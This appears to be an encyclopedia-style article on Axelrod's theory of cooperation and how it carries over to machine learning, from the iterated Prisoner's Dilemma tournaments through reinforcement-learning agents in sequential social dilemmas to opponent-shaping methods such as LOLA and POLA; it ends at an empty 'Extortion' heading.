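# Axelrod's theory of cooperation in machine learning: sequential social dilemmas, learned reciprocity and language models

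## Axelrod's tournaments and the first strategies found by machine search

Axelrod's theory of cooperation explains how self-interested players can come to cooperate when no authority forces them to. The political scientist Robert Axelrod developed it from two computer tournaments, whose results he published in 1980, and set it out in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The programs in those tournaments played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the same two players meet repeatedly. Axelrod concluded that reciprocity can sustain cooperation because players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish its absence. Machine learning researchers later used the same game to test whether programs that learn by themselves also learn to reciprocate.

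### The game and the tournaments

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod used these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Yet both players would prefer 3 points each to 1 each. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create this conflict. The repeated game adds the condition 2R > T + S. Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011) explain in *Multiagent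 Reinforcement Learning* that this condition stops the players from doing better by taking turns at cooperating and defecting. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

Axelrod collected 14 programs from game theorists in several disciplines for his first tournament, as he recalls in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987). Some were intricate, including one that modelled its opponent as a random process and used Bayesian inference to pick its next move. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and its average score over all matches determined its rank. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won by cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's last move.

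Axelrod circulated the results of the first tournament and invited entries for a second. He counted 62 entries from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists, though the surviving code contains 63 strategies. Matches in the first tournament had a fixed length, which a program could exploit by defecting near the end. In the second, the players did not know the length. Axelrod drew five match lengths from a distribution with a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move and used the same five for every pair. Anatol Rapoport resubmitted tit-for-tat, which had won the first tournament, and it won again.

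*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists the five properties that Axelrod credited for tit-for-tat's success. The strategy is nice (it is never the first to defect), provocable (it retaliates when the other player defects), forgiving (it returns to cooperation when the other player does), clear (the other player can understand it) and not envious (it does not try to outscore the other player).

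Tit-for-tat can never win a match, because it defects only in the round after its partner has defected. It therefore defects as often as its partner, or one time fewer if the partner defects in the last round, so it either draws or loses by T − S = 5 points. Against a program that always defects, it loses a 200-round match by 199 to 204. But two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each over 200 rounds, while two constant defectors earn 200 each. Tit-for-tat could win the tournament despite its lack of envy because programs were ranked by points rather than matches won, and it earned about 3 points a round with every partner that was willing to cooperate.

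### How long the future must be

Cooperation of this kind depends on the shadow of the future, which is how much later rounds matter to a player's current choice. If the players have probability w of meeting again after each round, a payoff k rounds ahead is weighted by w^k.

Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat except one newcomer. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the newcomer's last move, so the newcomer always faces an opponent that is about to either cooperate or defect. That leaves three candidates for a best reply.

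- Cooperating throughout earns R + wR + w²R + …, which is R/(1 − w).
- Defecting throughout earns T once and P ever after, or T + wP/(1 − w). This is no better than cooperating when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), here 1/2.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns T, S, T, S and so on, or (T + wS)/(1 − w²). This is no better than cooperating when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), here 2/3.

Tit-for-tat resists both deviations when w is at least the larger of the two thresholds, which is 2/3 with Axelrod's payoffs. At that value, matches last only three rounds on average. In the second tournament, w was above 0.996. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of algorithmic collusion, credits the stability result to a 1981 article by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton.

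In a population of tit-for-tat players, a newcomer who always cooperates earns just as much as they do, so selection does not remove it. Universal defection is also stable, at any w, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses the first round and never makes up the loss. Reciprocity can last once it is common, but the inequality gives no reason to expect it to become common.

### The tournament, rerun

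The code of the first tournament is lost. The Fortran code of the second tournament's strategies survives, but the final version of the program that ran the matches does not. Knight and colleagues made the old strategies compile with modern compilers and called the original functions from Python. In October 2025 they reported rerunning the tournament 25,000 times, enough to average out the effect of chance on strategies that make random moves.

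Tit-for-tat again had the highest mean score, 2.878 points a round, and won about 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which originally placed third, averaged 2.861 and won about 31%. A different random seed in 1980 could have produced a different winner. The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, dropped to twelfth. Its code contained a variable without a starting value, and it is unclear whether this bug affected the published ranking.

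Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it has ways to escape from mutual defection and from alternating defections. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative. The ways to escape matter when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round while the first cooperates, then the roles swap, and they keep alternating until another mistake occurs. That second mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. In a long enough match all four outcomes occur equally often, so the average score falls from 3 to 2.25 points a round, however rare the mistakes are.

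Knight and colleagues tested this by flipping 1% of all intended moves. The cooperation rate across the field fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost first place. Borufsen's entry came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than the field as a whole, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. Knight and colleagues concede that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, because many would have added some form of error correction if the rules had included noise.

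Tit-for-tat's success also depended a good deal on its opponents. The second-round entrants knew the results of the first round, and many wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with every possible combination of one to four extra strategies from a library of 209. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of these nearly 79 million tournaments, depending on how many strategies were added. Vincent Knight takes this as proof that the original field suited tit-for-tat unusually well, though it could also be read as proof of the strategy's strength. In a 2025 blog post, he writes that generalising from that tournament "is a mistake".

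A tournament of all 272 strategies supports Knight's reading. Borufsen's entry, the best of the original programs, came 16th, and machine search had produced 11 of the top 15. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes the training, which used evolutionary algorithms and particle swarm optimisation. Evolutionary algorithms breed new candidates from the best performers. In particle swarm optimisation, a group of candidates moves step by step toward the best settings that any of them has found. The strategies trained against more than 170 opponents, including many classic ones, so the tournament field was much like the one they had practised on. The leaders cooperated well with each other and appear to have gained by exploiting weaker programs.

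Knight and colleagues draw different advice from this and earlier work. They recommend that players be a little envious, and that they be nice if there is no noise or the game is long. Players should reciprocate both cooperation and defection, but be provocable in short matches and generous in noisy ones. They may also be clever, and should adjust to how cooperative the field is. Knight and colleagues thus keep Axelrod's advice on niceness and reciprocity, with conditions, but drop his warnings against envy and complexity. Some complicated entries from 1980 may have been better suited to a harsher contest than the one they entered, since the best of the original programs came fifth in the large tournament with 1% noise and third with 5%.

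### Axelrod's own machine search

Decades earlier, Axelrod had seen machine search find strategies that broke the rule of niceness. In 1987 he published an experiment with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates biological evolution. He limited the search to deterministic strategies that look back three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A string of 64 letters, each C or D, specifies the move to make after each history, and six more letters supply an imaginary history for the opening moves. There are 2^70 such strings, about 10^21, far too many to try one by one.

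Each run began with 20 random strings. Every string played 151-move games against eight representative entries from the second tournament. Scores against these eight accounted for 98% of the variance in scores against the whole field. A string with an average score got one mating, and a string one standard deviation above average got two. The program recombined pieces of the two parents' strings to make offspring and occasionally changed a letter at random. Each run lasted 50 generations, and Axelrod repeated the whole run 40 times.

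Most runs ended with populations that played much like tit-for-tat. The evolved strategies made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time, and the median member of a population did about as well. In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the median member did substantially better, scoring at least 450 points compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to see how the opponent would react. They then took advantage of the one representative strategy that could be exploited and established mutual cooperation with most of the others.

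Axelrod did not conclude that these strategies were better in general, because they had adapted to a fixed set of opponents. In a population where poor scorers die out, the players they exploited would become rare and their advantage would disappear. He therefore made ten further runs in which the 20 strings played one another. Cooperation fell at first, since most random strategies do not respond to what the other player does, and defection is the best reply to an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations, cooperation began to rise. Some players had begun to reciprocate cooperation, and they spread because they did well with each other and lost little to defectors. Ten runs with tiny populations are weak evidence, but they show that reciprocity can become common from a random start, which the stability condition could not establish.

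### From evolving strategies to learning ones

In reinforcement learning a player, called an agent, changes its own strategy, whereas a genetic algorithm changes the population and leaves each individual strategy fixed. The agent observes a state (here, the recent moves), chooses an action and receives a reward (here, the payoff of the round). Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, so every tournament strategy is a policy. The agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to increase its total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and it enters the sums the same way w did above.

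Many experiments use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. After each round the agent updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the new state, and α the learning rate; the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available next. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. In a suitably stable environment, the estimates converge to the true values. An independent, or naive, learner applies this method to a game as if the other player were a fixed part of the environment. But as Waltman and Kaymak (2006) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, the environment keeps changing if the other player also learns, so convergence is no longer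 guaranteed.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried both situations. Against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent, all their Q-learners learned to play optimally. With Axelrod's payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat depends on the discount factor γ. It is constant defection when γ is below 1/4, alternating between defection and cooperation when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and constant cooperation only when γ is above 2/3.

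Two learners playing each other had far more trouble, because each faced a partner that kept changing its behaviour and, unlike tit-for-tat, had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Sandholm and Crites varied how much history the agents saw, how long they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a lookup table or in a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best, though all the learners had some difficulty.

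A player who cannot remember a defection cannot punish it, so without memory, mutual defection is the only equilibrium even of the repeated game. Waltman and Kaymak cite an earlier experiment in which memoryless Q-learners always ended up defecting, but they also proved that such learners can settle on cooperation. Under simplifying assumptions, including almost no exploration and a learning rate of 1, the learners cooperate when R − P > 2(P − S) and defect when the inequality is reversed. Axelrod's payoffs are exactly on the boundary, with both sides equal to 2. Even when both learners cooperate, either could gain by defecting because the other cannot punish it, so their cooperation does not by itself show that they have learned reciprocity.

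With a memory of one round, cooperative equilibria do exist. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that three deterministic strategies can form a symmetric equilibrium between two learners:

- always defect;
- grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation;
- win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

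Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for learners that play against copies of themselves. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident and the other retaliates, they take turns defecting indefinitely, whereas if the other cooperates anyway, mutual cooperation resumes at once. Cooperating gives the higher payoff whenever γ exceeds 2/3, by the same inequality that protects tit-for-tat from alternators. A learner that explores will run into this situation and so has a reason to stop retaliating.

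Win-stay, lose-shift requires γ > (T − R)/(R − P). With Axelrod's payoffs the right-hand side equals 1, so no discount factor satisfies the condition. Patient players can still use Grim, but a single exploratory defection ends cooperation, which resumes only if both players happen to try cooperating in the same round.

Learners may not reach win-stay, lose-shift even where it is an equilibrium, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners in self-play, where both players act from one shared table of estimates, can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. The proof requires initial estimates that are optimistic enough about cooperation, so the starting values help determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

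Learners that reach it may not stay there, either. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied two separate learners that never stopped exploring. They measured the share of time the learners spent in each pair of strategies, over 200 million rounds for each of 13,680 parameter combinations. They also derived a threshold for γ above which win-stay, lose-shift should be harder to dislodge than constant defection, and it predicted well which of the two kinds of play dominated. When exploration is rare, the threshold is close to (T + P − R − S)/(R − P). With Axelrod's payoffs that is 1.5, which is above any possible γ, and more exploration only raises it. The formula therefore predicts that defection will dominate however much weight the learners give to the future.

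## Dilemmas that unfold over many steps, and reciprocity built in by design, from 2017

In all the experiments so far, the learners chose between two ready-made moves, cooperate and defect, which few real dilemmas offer. A fishing crew that wants to spare a shared stock has to work out where to fish, how much to catch and when to stop, and no single cast of the net counts as cooperation. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that cooperation is therefore a property of policies rather than of single actions. They added that it usually comes in degrees, and that players often have to act while seeing only part of what the others are doing.

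### Defining the dilemma

Their definition starts from a Markov game. At each step, each player observes part of the game's state and picks an action. The state and the actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with only one state. A researcher can test whether a larger game is a social dilemma in three steps.

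1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Policies that score below one threshold form the cooperating set, and policies that score above a higher threshold form the defecting set. Policies in between belong to neither.
2. Draw policies from the two sets, play them against each other for whole episodes, and average the rewards. Two cooperating policies give R, two defecting policies give P, and a mixed pair gives S to the cooperator and T to the defector.
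3. Check that R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and that at least one of T > R (greed) and P > S (fear) holds.

A game is a sequential social dilemma if it passes the test for at least one starting state. The test covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear tempt players to defect, as well as Chicken, in which only greed does, and the Stag Hunt, in which only fear does.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

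Leibo and colleagues tested this on two grid games for two players. Each player learned independently, using its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of Q-values. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the discount factor was normally 0.99.

In Gathering, each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player from the game for a while. The shooter gets no reward for this, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers measured defection by the rate of firing. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful or removal was brief. In most settings that qualified as a social dilemma, the estimated payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

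In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded, and the reward is higher if both are there. Larger group bonuses and wider radii led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other. Depending on the settings, the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Chicken game or a Stag Hunt.

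The researchers then changed the agents instead of the games:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more defection | more defection |
| Larger store of past experience | less defection | less defection |
| Larger neural network | more defection | less defection |

The effect of network size depends on which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so extra capacity favours defection. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination, so extra capacity favours cooperation. A payoff matrix doesn't show how hard each behaviour is to learn, so a larger network can have opposite effects in two games that both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma. This limits how far conclusions from Axelrod's game apply to games where players must also learn how to cooperate.

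### Why patient agents defected more

The effect of the discount factor appears to count against Axelrod's theory. In his account, a long "shadow of the future" supports cooperation, but here agents that gave later rewards more weight defected more.

Leibo and colleagues offer a likely explanation for Gathering, which is that the reward for removing a rival is delayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives up 2 apples now to aim and fire, and gains an extra 0.1 apples a step for the next 25 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra apples are worth about 2.2 now, so the attack is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only about 0.8, so it isn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the timing is reversed, because the temptation payoff arrives at once and any punishment comes later. The explanation doesn't obviously cover Wolfpack, where agents don't remove each other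 but patience had the same effect.

The agents' lack of memory may also have mattered, though this is an inference, since the experiment did not vary memory. The policies in Gathering depended only on what an agent could see at that moment. An agent that had been shot could not take the attack into account later, so shooting it carried little risk of retaliation, even though the two agents would keep interacting.

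Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that Q-learners with a memory of one round can sustain win-stay, lose-shift if they are patient enough and cooperating gives the partner more than twice what the cooperator gives up.

But memory and patience don't guarantee that learners will find cooperation. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average. The agents remembered only the previous round, and began each game as if both had just cooperated. They learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move whatever the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built reciprocity into their agents by design.

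### Tit-for-tat with a calculated punishment

Their test game, Coins, has become standard. Two players move around a 5 × 5 grid where coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players do best jointly when each leaves the other's coins alone.

Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), first trains against a copy of itself under two reward schemes. When each copy receives only its own reward, both learn to grab every coin, which becomes the defecting policy. When each receives the sum of both rewards, they learn to collect only coins of their own colour, which becomes the cooperative policy.

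The agent then meets an unknown partner for a single long game and begins by cooperating. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent runs simulations. Half of them start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and in both halves the two players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves is the partner's gain from deviating. The agent adds up these gains, and once the total passes a threshold, it plays the defecting policy for k steps before returning to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what the partner gained, where α is greater than 1.

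Suppose a coin appears every ten steps and the colours are equally common. If both players cooperate, each earns an average of 0.5 points per coin. If both grab everything and are equally quick, each earns 0.5 points per coin from pickups but loses 0.5 to the other's thefts, for an average of zero. Punishment therefore lowers the partner's score by 0.05 points per step. Ignoring discounting, 20 steps of punishment would cancel the 1 point a partner gains by stealing a coin. With α = 1.5, the partner has to lose more than 1.5 points, so the punishment lasts 31 steps.

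Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, with perfect estimates and no noise, the partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent does, provided that

V(cooperation) − V(defection) > d / γ.

The left-hand side is what the partner would lose, from any state, if both players switched to defection for good, and d is the most the partner can gain from a single deviation. The proof also assumes that the partner has no better reply to punishment than the defecting policy. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma the condition becomes γ > (T − R)/(T − P), the same threshold above which permanent defection earns less than cooperation against tit-for-tat.

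The agent came close to full cooperation in Coins when it played with another agent of the same type. The table gives average scores, and its last column shows how much more a partner scores by always cooperating than by always defecting.

| Strategy | Against itself | Against a constant defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | −58 |
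| Grim | 2 | 2 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 33 |

Grim, which here switches to defection for good after any departure from the cooperative policy, did no better than constant defection. A game with many steps allows many harmless departures, such as taking a different route to the same coin. amTFT scores an action by how much the partner gains from it, so a harmless detour scores close to zero.

The results were weaker in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gets 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Two amTFT agents scored −2 each, compared with −7 for two defectors. The reported gain from cooperating with amTFT was 2.5 points, but constant cooperators and constant defectors both scored −4 against it in the full tournament results, so the incentive to cooperate was small at best.

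Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner in Coins against a fixed partner. It learned to exploit a constant cooperator and to grab coins from a constant defector, but with amTFT it learned to cooperate. So a selfish learner can learn to cooperate if its partner makes defection less rewarding than cooperation. Later methods such as LOLA pursue the same effect by modelling how the partner learns.

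All this requires the agent to know both players' rewards, train both policies before the game, and have a simulator accurate enough to look ahead. The players also need an agreed way to cooperate, because if several exist, a partner who seems to defect may be cooperating in a different way.

### Rewarding agents for matching niceness

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted reciprocity that agents could learn as they played, in games with more than two players. Besides Coins, they used two games in which apples are worth 1 point each:

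- **Harvest.** Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that has been stripped bare never recovers. Everyone gains if the players hold back, but each is tempted to take the last apples before someone else does.
- **Cleanup.** Apples grow only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and a player who leaves the orchard to clear it earns nothing for the work.

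Each game had one "innovator", an ordinary selfish learner, and the remaining players were "imitators". An imitator receives the normal reward plus a penalty that grows with the gap between its own niceness and the innovator's:

penalty = (N_imitator − N_innovator)²

In one variant, the researchers defined niceness by hand for each game, for instance as the amount of waste a player had recently cleared. In the other, a "niceness network" learned it. The network estimates the imitator's future reward twice, once from the innovator's state alone and once from its state and action. The difference between the two estimates is how much that action helps or hurts the imitator. N is the sum of these differences over the episode, each multiplied by 0.95 for every step since it occurred, so an action loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

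Eccles and colleagues designed the imitators to be nice, provocable, forgiving and clear, four properties they took from Axelrod. The fading weights make the imitators forgiving. Clarity here means responding within the same episode, since otherwise the innovator cannot connect its actions with their consequences.

In five-player Cleanup, the innovator learned to go to the river from time to time, and several imitators joined it. The group cleaned and earned far more than a group of selfish learners. In Harvest, the selfish learners took most of their apples early. On average, they picked an apple a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas perfectly even picking would average halfway. Groups with imitators also over-harvested at first but later recovered. The hand-made measure worked faster and better than the learned one, as one would expect, since the imitators didn't have to learn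 it.

Cooperation depended on the imitators staying. When the researchers continued training with only copies of a trained Cleanup innovator, cleaning quickly declined. This fits Axelrod's view that self-interested players cooperate because others reciprocate. The result does not show that reciprocity can spread by itself, because four of the five players in the original group received an extra reward for reciprocating.

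In Coins, both kinds of imitator improved on selfish play but fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues attribute this to amTFT's sudden switch between two distinct policies, which is easier to learn from than a gradual adjustment. But their method needs no simulator, no policies trained in advance and no access to other players' rewards. It also handles Cleanup better, where the best joint plan has some players cleaning while others eat, so players can't all be judged against a single cooperative policy. The imitator does need to see the innovator's states and actions. The niceness network also needs a symmetric game, because the imitator uses a network trained on the innovator's behaviour to rate its own.

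### How standard learners do now

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt these games to run on graphics processors, which makes training at least 50 times faster than in an earlier, widely used suite. They trained independent learners with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts a policy directly. Each agent received either its own reward or a reward shared by the whole group.

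| Game | Players | Return with own reward | Return with shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 7 | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0 | 970 |

Selfish learners still fail where they failed before, and in Clean Up they earned nothing. Sharing rewards fully isn't always best, since the Clean Up return was higher, at 1,780, when agents valued another player's reward half as much as their own. This is probably because a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped.

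The two group games are also hard for different reasons. In Harvest the problem is mainly fear, because one defector can strip the patches the others are sparing. In Clean Up it is greed, because apples grow only if at least three players clean, but once enough do, any other player earns more by staying in the orchard.

The choice of algorithm may matter too. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reports that in a similar game with a shared stock of apples, PPO learners consistently over-harvested and did not recover even with prolonged training, while learners that reuse older experience, such as deep Q-networks, behaved differently in the long run.

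Language models also have trouble with these games. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules, which the models had to discover over five trials. In teams of five copies of the same model, fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river in Clean Up, and every team eventually used up the apples in Harvest. Claude Opus 5.5 performed best in both games. In mixed teams, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage, but it couldn't stop the apples in Harvest from running out.

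A standard learner can do much better with a partner that reciprocates, and a reciprocating agent no longer needs as much advance knowledge as amTFT did. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that never sees its partner's reward. It predicts how the partner will respond to each of its actions, then uses its own Q-function with the roles swapped to estimate what the result is worth to the partner. Adding this estimate to its own value produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces a hostile one. The agent learns both policies during play and switches to the hostile one for a fixed number of steps when the partner's actions have harmed it too much.

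In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two PPO learners ended in mutual defection, with a joint score of 2 points a round. A PPO learner and the switching agent together scored 5.99 out of a possible 6. Conditional punishment was essential, since a version that always cooperated earned only 0.7 points a round while its PPO partner earned 3.7. In a small two-player version of Cleanup, the switching agent and its PPO partner had a joint score of 16, while the version that always cooperated reached 18 with its partner and two PPO learners reached 14. Runs varied enough that these results overlap. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. Their method also assumes that both players have the same actions and similar incentives, and so far it handles only two players.

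## Agents that shape how their partners learn, from 2018

The reciprocating agents described so far had retaliation or imitation written into them. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2018, introduced a learning rule from which reciprocity can emerge by itself. An agent that uses this rule, called LOLA, maximises only its own reward, but it takes into account how its behaviour changes what its partner learns next. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a partner to cooperate with.

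### Looking one learning step ahead

Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that define the agent's policy and θ₂ for those of its partner, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted returns. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ is the change in V₁ per unit change in each of the agent's parameters, and δ is the step size. The rule does not account for θ₂ changing too. LOLA corrects this in three steps.

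1. Suppose the partner is a naive learner about to take the step Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, with step size η.
2. Maximise the agent's return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is roughly V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.
3. Differentiate with respect to θ₁. The partner's step depends on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour determines what pays for the partner.

The result is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

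The second term in the brackets is the shaping term. Its first factor measures how much the agent gains when the partner's parameters change. The second factor, a mixed second derivative, measures how much the agent can redirect the partner's learning by changing its own parameters.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. The partner cooperates with probability p, which costs it 1 point and gives the agent 3. If it does, the agent repays the favour one round later with probability q, at the same cost and benefit. With a discount factor of 0.96, the returns are

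V₁ = p(3 − 0.96q) and V₂ = p(2.88q − 1).

Let p and q both be 0.5. The naive gradient on q is −0.96 × 0.5 = −0.48, so a naive agent reciprocates less and less. Once q drops below about 0.35, the partner does better by not cooperating, so it stops too. The shaping term is the product of the agent's gain per unit of p (3 − 0.48 = 2.52), the mixed derivative (2.88) and the partner's step size η, or about 7.26η. It outweighs the naive gradient when η exceeds about 0.066, which gives the agent a selfish reason to reciprocate.

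### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3 and a discount factor of 0.96. Each agent remembered only the previous round. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 a round, close to the −1 for full cooperation, while the naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 for full defection. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the LOLA agents' probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66.4%.

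A separate experiment mixed the two kinds of learner. The table gives the average reward of the learner named in each row.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A learner does better using LOLA whether its partner is a naive learner or another LOLA agent. When a naive learner meets a LOLA agent, both benefit, but the naive learner earns less. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order LOLA, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earns against the same partner, so they found no incentive for an arms race.

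In the Coin Game, where taking the other player's coins counts as defection, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour.

### Objections to LOLA

To reach that 80%, each agent had to read its partner's parameters, which a real rival would be unlikely to reveal. Foerster and colleagues therefore also had each agent estimate its partner's policy from the partner's moves. The agents still learned to cooperate, but less reliably, and the share of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60%.

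LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) objects to this inconsistency. The poor result of second-order LOLA suggests that a more accurate assumption doesn't necessarily help.

A third problem is that LOLA's outcome depends on how the policy is represented. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that agents using simple tables of probabilities learned tit-for-tat, while agents using neural networks often ended up always defecting in the same game. Agents using tables stopped learning tit-for-tat when the researchers recoded the table so that one entry also affected the other four, even though the agents could still express every policy.

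Their alternative, POLA, chooses the new parameters θ that maximise

V₁(θ, the partner's updated policy) − β D(old policy, new policy),

where D measures how much the agent's action probabilities change and β sets the penalty for changing them. The agent assumes that the partner updates in the same way. Everything in this expression depends on behaviour alone. Two pairs of agents that behave identically before an update therefore behave identically after it, provided that the problem has a single best solution. Solving it exactly is usually infeasible, but Zhao and colleagues' approximations reached reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA, including when agents had to estimate each other's policies.

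Shaping can also hurt both players. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) let agents predict each other's moves in one-round games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA learners almost always cooperated if they assumed that their partner's learning steps were about three times their true size. In Chicken, each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves. A LOLA learner that assumed a threefold step averaged 33.0 points, while an opponent that assumed the true step averaged 9.8. When both learners used the original method's simplified gradients and assumed large steps, they could both end up driving straight, each expecting the other to swerve.

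Stable opponent shaping (SOS), a variant of LOLA, reduces the shaping term where it would do damage. In a coordination game designed to expose LOLA's weakness, two SOS learners earned more than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. Hutter points out that choosing between the two algorithms is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two SOS learners did no better than two naive learners.

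### Extortion

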